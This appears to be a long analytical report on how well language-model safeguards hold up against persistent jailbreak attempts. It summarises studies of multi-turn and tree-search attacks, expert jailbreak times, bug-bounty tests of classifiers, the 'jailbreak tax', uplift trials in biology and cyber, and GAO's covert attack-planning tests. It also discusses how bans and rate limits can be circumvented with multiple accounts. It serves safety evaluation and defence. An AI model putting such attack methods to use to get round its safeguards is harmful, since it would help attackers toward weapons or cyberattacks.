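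Downstream defences may also weaken as models improve. Many work by making an attack so slow and tedious that most people won't bother. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that these defences fail against a machine that never gets tired, and that only barriers that block an attack outright will hold. Replacing one kind with the other takes time and money, and the burden falls mainly on people who didn't build the models. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this. For instance, now that any photograph could be fake, everyone has to learn new ways of judging what is real.

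Some downstream defences depend on a provider passing on what it knows. Meta said it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks. OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 for discussing gun violence with ChatGPT but decided the conversations didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the attacker had got around the ban by opening a second account.

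## How much persistence gains an attacker

Opening a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, takes persistence but no technical skill. Some researchers want every test of a safeguard to include an attacker who keeps trying. Others think single-try scores are informative enough, since they are cheap to produce, repeatable and closer to what most people do. How much this choice matters depends on whether persistence adds a percentage point or two to an attacker's chance of success or multiplies it by ten. Nasr and colleagues found very large gains from persistence in 2025, mostly against defences published by researchers. Newer measurements cover commercial models.

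### Single prompts and conversations

The largest comparison comes from Cisco, a networking company that also sells products for securing AI systems. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers. They sent 30,090 single prompts (2,006 per model) and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can respond to a refusal by rewording the request, adopting a role or escalating gradually. The table gives the attack success rates for nine of the models.

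| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

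The success rate rose ninefold for GPT-5.4, fivefold for Claude Opus 4.5 and fourfold for Gemini 3 Pro. Repeating single prompts could produce similar gains. If each prompt succeeded independently, ten would give a 24% chance of at least one success against GPT-5.4, and five would give a 10% chance against Claude Opus 4.5. Since a conversation contains several messages, we can't conclude from these increases that adapting to refusals works better than simply asking again.

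Persistence can't explain why attacks on the three Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. An attacker can always open a long conversation with the prompt that works best on its own, so extra turns shouldn't lower the chance of success. The two tests must differ in some other way, most likely in the requests they used. The single prompts that succeeded most often asked for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories included murder, bomb threats and extracting a model's hidden instructions. If the change of requests could halve the success rate for Nova Lite, it could also account for some of the rise in the other models.

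Scoring errors may account for more of it. Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing dataset and didn't recheck them. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful. Then a model that never gave harmful help would score about 2% on single prompts, close to Claude Opus 4.5's result. If the judge scored every reply in a five-reply conversation, the same model would score nearly 10%, because the judge would have five chances to make a mistake. Errors of that size could explain most of Claude's apparent fivefold increase, but not Gemini 3 Pro's 73%.

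The study also tested the models without the content filters that a finished product may add, and Cisco chose the prompts partly because they were hard to resist. The rates therefore don't predict how often an attack on a commercial chat service would succeed. Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since companies that distrust developers' safeguards are more likely to buy their own.

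Even so, the results give some support for using single-prompt scores. Leaving Nova aside, the five Claude models and the two full-size GPT models all scored below 5% on single prompts and between 11% and 25% on multi-turn attacks. Gemini 3 Pro and both versions of Grok scored at least 18% on single prompts and at least 43% on multi-turn attacks. A single-prompt test would have separated those two groups correctly. It would have been a poor way to choose between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were about half a point apart on single prompts and 13.5 points apart on multi-turn attacks.

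### The same requests, attacked in different ways

A study of three Anthropic models isolates persistence better, because the requests stay the same from one attack to the next. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from malware to bad financial advice. Small open-weight models with their refusals removed wrote the adaptive attacks. There were four classes of attack:

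- Static obfuscation puts each request into six fixed disguises, such as an encoding or a role-play template.
- Persuasion has the attacking model rewrite the request once, with a plausible reason for asking. It gets no feedback from the target.
- Iterative refinement rewrites the request after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams.
- Tree search develops several rewordings at once and drops the unpromising ones, for up to three rounds.

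Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, called the answer harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (partial runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

On Opus 4.8, tree search appears to be 50 times as successful as static obfuscation, but part of that gap comes from how Franco counted attempts. Franco counted a whole tree search as one attempt but each of the six static disguises as a separate attempt, which gives static obfuscation a success rate of 0.17% (80 of 46,956). If each of those 80 successes was on a different request, static obfuscation succeeded on 1% of requests, and tree search did about eight times as well. That is still a large difference, and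 Franco is probably right that well-known encodings and templates no longer work on these models.

Persuasion is a better baseline for measuring what persistence adds because, like tree search, it uses a language model to write a convincing request. Going from one persuasive message to a full tree search multiplied the success rate by 12 on Fable 5, by nearly 3 on Opus 4.8, and by 1.15 on Fable 5.1. A developer who tested only with single persuasive messages would have ranked the three models in the same order as tree search did, but would have greatly underestimated how often a persistent attacker could succeed against Fable 5. The estimate for Fable 5.1 would have been nearly right.

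Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models, and its high score for persuasion may partly reflect a change in the attacker. Franco tested it several months after the other two, using a newer attacking model. Better writing would help persuasion, which gets only one message, more than search, which can correct its mistakes, so the change could have narrowed the gap between them. Franco considers the direction of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 reliable but its size uncertain. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

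Most successful searches succeeded early. On Fable 5.1, the first round succeeded on 4.7% of all requests, accounting for 364 of the 670 successes in Franco's round-by-round count. If each round independently had that same chance of success, three rounds would succeed on about 13% of requests, but they succeeded on under 9%. Later rounds also usually try more rewordings than the first, so the return per rewording fell even faster. As with Llama 2, a likely reason is that some requests are much easier to succeed with than others.

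However, both attacks were limited to a small number of prompts. In the usual form of the algorithm, a three-round search with Franco's settings sends at most 24 prompts per request. Iterative refinement could send up to 96 and did no better on Opus 4.8, although it was run on only some of the requests. These results are weak evidence about what a person could achieve by working on one model for a week, learning what its filters miss and building a reusable jailbreak.

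The searches failed on more than nine requests in ten, so Franco's conclusion that the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure" is too strong. It fits some subjects much better than others. Across persuasion and tree search, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded on 46% of requests about psychological manipulation. On cybersecurity requests, tree search succeeded on 11.4% against Opus 4.8 but only 0.6% against Fable 5 and 1.1% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic guards the Fable models with extra cyber classifiers, which may partly explain the gap, though Franco didn't set out to model a full production system.

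The judging standard can affect the measured success rate as much as persistence does. For persuasion and tree search together, the success rate on Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one judge's vote is enough and 1.4% if all five must agree. That sevenfold difference is larger than the gain from persistence on the same model.

### Expert hours

A universal jailbreak usually takes more than a few dozen automated prompts to develop, so researchers often measure the effort in hours of expert work. By December 2025, AISI had found jailbreaks for every system it tested, and they extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In its tests, experts working on biological requests took ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

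Each model was timed only once, which is very little data. If an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour of work, the time needed will vary enormously by luck. Under that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio between the two models' average times runs from roughly 1 to more than 1,000. The assumption probably exaggerates the role of luck, because experts work through their options in a fairly orderly way. A public jailbreak had worked on the first model, but the second required a new one, which is better evidence of progress than the timings.

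Experts' jailbreak times from 2026 are still measured in hours. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.5 that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including ones where the model took many actions in sequence. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the changes worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT when AISI's findings came out.

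GPT-5.5 is one of the few models tested with both static attacks and a persistent expert. Timm and colleagues tried their random and expert-guided static attacks on it and found no universal jailbreaks in any domain, including cyber. A few months earlier, six hours of adaptive work had been enough to find one. The comparison isn't exact, because Timm and colleagues used different requests and tested the model after OpenAI had updated it. But a buyer who saw only the static result would not have known about the earlier jailbreak.

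AISI also tested the launch version of Fable 5 and, according to SC Media, found a jailbreak within a few hours that worked for single questions about discovering and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it had extended the method to malicious requests in which the model uses tools over several steps, but it never got the model to complete a long attack. AISI warned against using these times to measure Fable 5's relative robustness, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Anthropic said, according to Quartz (2026), that thousands of hours of testing by AISI and others before launch had found no universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true, since a jailbreak for one kind of cyber question may not be broad enough for Anthropic to call it universal.

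Long attacks are harder partly because the attacker has to get past the safeguards at every step. If a jailbreak works on 90% of steps and a single block ends the task, the attacker has only a 12% chance of completing 20 steps. An attacker who can retry blocked steps will do better, but each retry gives the developer another chance to notice.

### Thousands of hours on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most data on what happens when many people attack one system for a long time. In the first test described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, with a prize of up to $15,000. They had to find one jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

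Anthropic then changed the system to refuse fewer harmless requests, and in February 2025 invited the public to attack it. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline.

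The two results are compatible, although the second looks much worse than the first. If people found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they would find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The tests also differed in their questions and in the system under attack, so they can't show whether the practical version was weaker than the prototype.

Before the public test, Anthropic also ran 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts against the practical version. They succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers. Participants in the public test needed thousands of hours to find a universal jailbreak, far longer than a 4.4% success rate would suggest, because a method that gets eight detailed harmful answers is much harder to find than a prompt that gets one. Single-try success rates can therefore overstate or understate the danger from a persistent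 attacker, depending on what the attacker needs.

Cunningham and colleagues later tested four more versions in the same way, paying up to $35,000 for a jailbreak. The serious breaks in the table are what they call high-risk vulnerabilities, which get answers to more than five of the eight questions. The people who found the breaks estimated the hours themselves.

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Hours to find |
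|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 27 on average for the four that answered all eight |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 100 for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 33 on average |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 30 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, which uses a probe as its first stage, and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. They found one serious break, which puts the system's rate of serious breaks per attempt at about a quarter of the oldest version's. That is too few breaks to be sure of an improvement, because if the production system had been as weak as the oldest version, testers would still have found no more than one about 12% of the time.

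The 1,736 hours were spent by a crowd, most of whom found nothing, while the person who succeeded took 30 hours, less than a working week. The 30-hour figure is more relevant to a developer worried about one talented attacker, while a developer worried about people of ordinary skill can take some comfort from the hundreds of hours that produced nothing. Neither number covers the specialists outside the paid programme who broke the two-stage version with automated tools.

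Persistent attackers can also benefit from software bugs. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. An attacker who returns every week may find a bug introduced by a faulty update, which a test of one fixed version would miss.

### Bans, limits and repairs

All these tests made persistence easier than it would be for a real attacker. In the public test of Anthropic's classifiers, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although it said that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those people found.

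Bans protect a model most when its safeguards are already hard to break. Suppose each attempt carries a 1% risk of a ban, so an account lasts about 100 attempts on average. At the production system's rate of one serious break in 198,000 attempts, an attacker would go through about 2,000 accounts for each break. An attacker running a 24-prompt tree search, however, would finish it without a ban 79% of the time.

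A rate limit, which caps how many messages an account can send in a given period, has a similar effect. If the limit were 100 messages a day, one account would need more than five years to send 198,000 messages, but 100 accounts could send them in about 20 days.

A provider has to keep records to link accounts or sessions to one person. According to City AM's *‘Safe’ version of Anthropic’s Mythos model hits market*, Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to combat jailbreaks. That should help Anthropic connect attempts that look innocent individually. It helps less against someone who spreads the work over several months, and it reduces other users' privacy.

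Traffic that passes through another company's service may be harder to police. Franco reached the Anthropic models through a hosted gateway and sent hundreds of thousands of hostile attempts. Two of the campaigns ended early, one because of a software bug and the other because the credit ran out. Neither ended because of a ban. This is weak evidence about enforcement in general, but it suggests someone with similar access could persist for a long time.

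According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI may ask a suspicious user to apply for its vetted cyber programme instead of banning them. This suits cybersecurity, where a persistent user may well be a defender. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" in this field. A policy strict enough to stop attackers quickly would also penalise professionals who ask about software flaws all day.

Repair limits how long a successful attacker can use what they have found. If finding a jailbreak takes *S* days and the developer blocks it *R* days later, an attacker who immediately starts looking for another will have a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

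*R* ÷ (*S* + *R*)

An expert who needs one working day to find a jailbreak will have a working one 97% of the time if repairs take 30 days, and half the time if they take one day. If the search takes ten days and the repair one, this falls to 9%. Fast repair therefore helps much more when jailbreaks are also slow to find. An attacker who needs only one answer benefits from the first jailbreak even if it is later repaired.

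Developers can repair some weaknesses before release. Anthropic had AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attack several versions of its classifiers before deploying models such as Claude Opus 4. To fix a jailbreak after release, a developer first has to learn about it. Anthropic has said it will run a programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, according to a later Quartz article (2026). The severity scale Anthropic is developing with other companies includes how easy a jailbreak is to discover, which would help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

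An attacker has no reason to report a jailbreak, so the developer also has to search its own records. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content, according to Kovacs in SecurityWeek. This is mildly reassuring, but if the review relied on the same kinds of classifier as the safeguards, it could have missed a jailbreak that fooled them.

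Repairs can also make safeguards flag more harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that this happened during routine coding when it redeployed Fable 5 with a new cyber classifier. It also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, but that doesn't show how much the repair achieved. A useful measure would be how many more hours the same experts needed to get past the safeguards after the change. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published that figure for the repairs described here.

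### A test with enforcement switched on

The evidence does not show how quickly comparable attackers succeed against a live product with and without the measures meant to stop them. A developer could recruit testers of similar skill and randomly assign them to two versions of the same service, one with working bans, rate limits and repairs, and the other with only refusals and filters. All testers would work on the same requests, and people would check the answers that the judges counted as harmful. The researchers would record the attempts, hours and accounts each tester used before the first success and before a universal jailbreak.

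The result should be a curve showing the share of testers who have succeeded after one attempt, ten attempts, an hour, a day and so on. It would have to include testers who gave up, since averaging over only those who succeeded makes a safeguard look easier to break than it is. The start of the curve would give the single-try score, so both sides of the dispute could find their preferred number in the same data. The single-try test would be enough for comparing models if they kept roughly the same order along the whole curve, but not if their curves crossed, as they might for closely matched models, judging by the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

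A third group should send the same number of prompts without seeing the replies. Comparing this group with testers who can see the replies would show how much of an attacker's gain comes from adapting and how much from having more tries, which we can't tell from Cisco's figures.

If an average expert needs about six hours, as AISI did with GPT-5.5, then 20 experts in each of the three groups would need a few hundred hours in total, or more if enforcement works well. That is much less than the 1,736 hours testers spent on Anthropic's production system. With 20 successes in each of two groups, the researchers could estimate the ratio of the groups' average times to within a factor of about two in either direction. Timing one expert on each model leaves a thousandfold range. The developer would have to take part, because an outsider who gets banned usually can't tell which attempt caused the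 ban.

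## How much a jailbroken model helps its user

Most tests of jailbreaks stop once the model gives a harmful answer. That answer adds to the danger only if it is good enough to use and the user can act on it. Even fluent instructions may fail completely because of one wrong step. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon and see whether it works, so they mostly use harmless tasks as stand-ins.

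### Accuracy before and after a jailbreak

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, asked whether jailbreaking makes a model less competent. It takes expertise to tell whether a harmful answer is any good, and even an expert can't tell whether the same model would have done better without the jailbreak. The researchers avoided both problems by using mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. They measured a model's accuracy, made the model refuse these questions through instructions or extra training, then jailbroke it and measured its accuracy again. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

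jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

The second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, originally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems. It solved only about 8%, a relative drop of 91%, when another language model got past its refusals by repeatedly rewording the request. Some of the loss may come from rewording that garbled the problem. In some runs, the researchers told the rewording model to change only the surrounding text.

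Other attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy. One of them filled the prompt with examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions. But this attack got past the refusals on fewer than 20% of the biology questions, so an attacker would have got correct answers to about one in six of them at most. Across all eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy. A success rate alone therefore doesn't show how much useful help an attacker gets.

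The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the refusals its developer had trained into it. They rewrote mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, which made the model refuse most of them. They also wrote control versions about unicorns and magic potions to check whether odd wording alone caused mistakes. Jailbreaking reduced accuracy by up to 26% compared with the control. In one problem about the difference between two workers' pay, a model correctly answered 20 kilograms when the goods were harmless, but after a jailbreak it answered 7 kilograms for the drug-trafficking version.

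Someone who could have solved the problem alone would probably notice that 7 was wrong, but someone who needed the model's help might not. The jailbreak tax is therefore likely to hurt novices more than experts.

### Stronger models lose less

The models in that study are old. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five newer Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had been attacking Anthropic's real safeguards. On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% with no limit on its thinking.

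Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models in the Llama family. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different kinds of jailbreaks. In the newer study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks put the question into a code, which weaker models often couldn't decode. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models and found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and success at decoding. A more capable model can decode more of these questions, but it can't recover a detail that a rewording has removed.

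The average also matters less than it seems to, because attackers can choose their jailbreak and most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The most effective was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and others published in 2026. Depending on the model, it got past the classifier on 23 to 25 of 25 harmful biology prompts, and it reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Versions that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't reduce accuracy any further.

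Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, concluded that developers shouldn't rely on the jailbreak tax to argue that a model is safe to release. I give this some extra weight because the opposite conclusion would have suited their employer.

The reported jailbreak tax may be slightly too low. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best score. An attacker who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which way works best, although they could practise on questions with known answers.

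Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on longer tasks. Questions that required a lot of reasoning lost more accuracy than questions that mostly required recall (21.8% against 12.0% for the two extremes). In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 had to take a series of actions, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Small losses at each step can add up. If a model's chance of getting each step right falls from 98% to 96%, its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake falls from 67% to 44%.

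### Jailbreaks that last through a long task

A loss of that size would be reassuring in cybersecurity, where OpenAI expects a serious attack to require dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if each exchange required its own jailbreak, the model's performance would suffer and the attacker's costs would rise steeply. A universal jailbreak avoids both problems.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which AISI looked for jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

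Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

AISI's testers could see OpenAI's exact policy wording, the monitoring model's reasoning and how the classifiers labelled each attempt, so an outsider would probably take much longer to find the same jailbreaks. But a jailbroken model would be just as capable when an outsider used it, so the testers' access is no reason to doubt the finding that jailbroken models keep their ability.

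OpenAI also measured the loss. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model can use software tools hundreds of times.

| Jailbreak | Blocking by safeguards | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 83.6% |
| Best one found | Off | 83.0% |
| Best one found | On, before fixes | 10.0% |
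| Best one found | On, after fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak tax here is 0.7%. The drop from 83% to 10% came from blocking, so an attacker who avoided the blocks would have had nearly all of the model's capability. The final 0% is good evidence that OpenAI fixed this jailbreak, but not that its safeguards would stop a new one.

The loss was much smaller than the 40% in Anthropic's preliminary test, and it isn't clear why. The two companies used different models, tasks and jailbreaks. One possible reason is that a model working on software can run its code, detect a failure and try again, while a wrong answer to a biology question usually gives no such feedback. If the result holds for newer models, someone who jailbreaks GPT-6.2 Astra will get most of the ability the model used to solve AISI's hardest cyber range.

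### Attack plans in under 12 hours

The evidence on planning physical attacks comes from government investigators rather than a benchmark. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released in November, describes secret tests of the four most-used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each.

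Safeguards activated on all four chatbots during the tests. The chatbots refused requests or removed information, or the company suspended the account. The investigators got past these obstacles with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after doing its own research and surveillance and interviewing experts, who also advised on which parts it could check safely. The experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

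The tests are strong evidence that people could get past the safeguards of early 2026 without unusual methods. GAO ran only one test on each chatbot, but four successes in four attempts would be unlikely if success were rare. If all four chatbots were equally easy to get past, the chance of success would be above 47% with 95% confidence. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards. GAO hasn't published which chatbot produced which plan, so readers can't use the results to compare the chatbots.

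The tests are weaker evidence about how much the chatbots helped. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new", but says the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. That would save a lot of time, but GAO had no comparison group trying to write the same plans with a search engine. The investigators were also professionals, so an ordinary user might have taken longer or failed to notice a mistake. Nobody carried out the plans, so their feasibility is a matter of expert judgement.

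Saving time could matter even if all the information is public. Somebody who is angry today may lose interest during weeks of research, and long preparation gives friends and police more chances to notice. Saving time would matter much less to a patient group whose main difficulty is getting materials or avoiding detection.

A randomised trial could measure the time saved without creating a plan that could be used on a real building. Researchers could invent a town, with maps, public records and news stories, and ask volunteers to plan a break-in at one of its buildings. Everyone could search the same documents, but only half would have a chatbot with its safeguards off. Experts who didn't know which group had written each plan would judge whether it was workable, and the researchers would compare how long the groups took to produce a workable one. A professional security team could then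 try some of the plans on a similar building set up with guards. If GAO's estimate is right, most of the chatbot group would finish within a day or two and almost nobody else would, so even a small trial should detect the difference.

### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

Biology has the best trials, and their results depend heavily on whether the tasks involved hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had several models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

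The design was only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models, while the other 47 usually did a single task under one condition. But such flaws are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. This comparison is less convincing because the experts had no AI help and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

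The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Access to information was apparently not the main problem, since almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. For many questions of this kind, an attacker in 2025 may not have needed much of a jailbreak.

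In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of help carries over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other half to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and without instruction, and the models had no safety classifiers to get past.

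| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The first result shows no benefit from the models, but it is based on only nine successes. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks were far harder than expected, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

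Some results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. Still, an effect as large as the fourfold gain on computer tasks looks unlikely for these models and participants.

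Participants had trouble both getting good answers and using them. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, even though nobody had jailbroken them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. Participants who used the models more heavily were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

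Neither trial provides much evidence about the models of late 2026. The newest model in the laboratory trial was Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only in the last week. A real attacker would have to obtain materials and equipment, which the researchers supplied, but could practise for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

A new laboratory trial should use current models and include three groups: one with the internet only, one with a model whose safeguards are off, and one with the same model under a jailbreak. Comparing the last two groups would show how much the jailbreak tax matters to somebody doing real work. But the trial would have to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, each group would need about 320 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. With sessions as long as those in the 2025 trial, just two groups of that size would take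 about 100,000 hours of participants' time. The trial could be smaller if it recruited people with some laboratory training, so that more of them finish, or if its main outcome were the number of steps completed.

### When the model can do the work

Cyberattacks are different because they happen entirely on computers, so a model connected to the right software can carry out the steps itself. The evidence has changed quickly as models have improved at this.

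RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. The trial was designed to measure how much AI helps people who are less skilled than expert attackers. Its 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, summarise what appears to be the same trial. They report that the benefit from AI was not statistically significant and that participants almost never completed the harder challenges, even with AI. As in the laboratory trial, the lack of a significant result doesn't show that the benefit was zero. If hardly anyone in either group can complete a challenge, results on that challenge can't differ much between the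 groups.

RAND then compared people with AI agents, models that plan and carry out a task with little supervision. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise. The models behind this conclusion came only a few months after the trial ended.

Better models partly explain this, but the way people use them has also changed. In the trial, a person had to understand the model's advice and apply it. An agent can skip that step, and the biology study had already found that novices using models often did worse than the models alone. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current agent.

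The comparison with agents also leaves the question open, because it measures what the agent can do rather than what a novice would achieve with it. A novice still has to choose a target, set up the software, notice when the agent is stuck and avoid getting caught. With a hosted model, they must also keep a jailbreak working throughout the task. AISI's results for GPT-5.6 show that experts could do this before release, but they don't show that a novice could.

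Researchers could measure how much an agent helps its user by randomly assigning novices to three groups. The first would use ordinary hacking tools, the second a current agent with its safeguards on, and the third the same agent with its safeguards off. The second group could use any jailbreak they found online. Everyone would attack the same simulated networks, and a security team would monitor some of those networks. The gap between the first and third groups would show how much the agent can help, and the gap between the second and third would show how much of that help the safeguards prevent.

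This trial could be much smaller than the one in biology if agents help as much as RAND's conclusion suggests. If 5% of novices succeeded with ordinary tools and 50% with an unrestricted agent, 20 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The trial would also be quick, because an agent can finish in hours what took the laboratory volunteers weeks. Researchers could therefore repeat it for each major model.

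## What malicious users do when a model refuses

An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, switch to another model, work without one, or lose interest. Volunteers in a trial, by contrast, keep working because they were asked to. A test that allows one try per request is close to reality only if most attackers lose interest after a refusal. Much of the evidence on how attackers respond comes from threat reports, in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe malicious users whose accounts they have banned.

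### A campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped asking. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

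OpenAI found matching posts online, and they did not appear to come from its models. The user's other reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the organisation's own computers. A refusal from one chatbot was unlikely to stop an organisation of that size.

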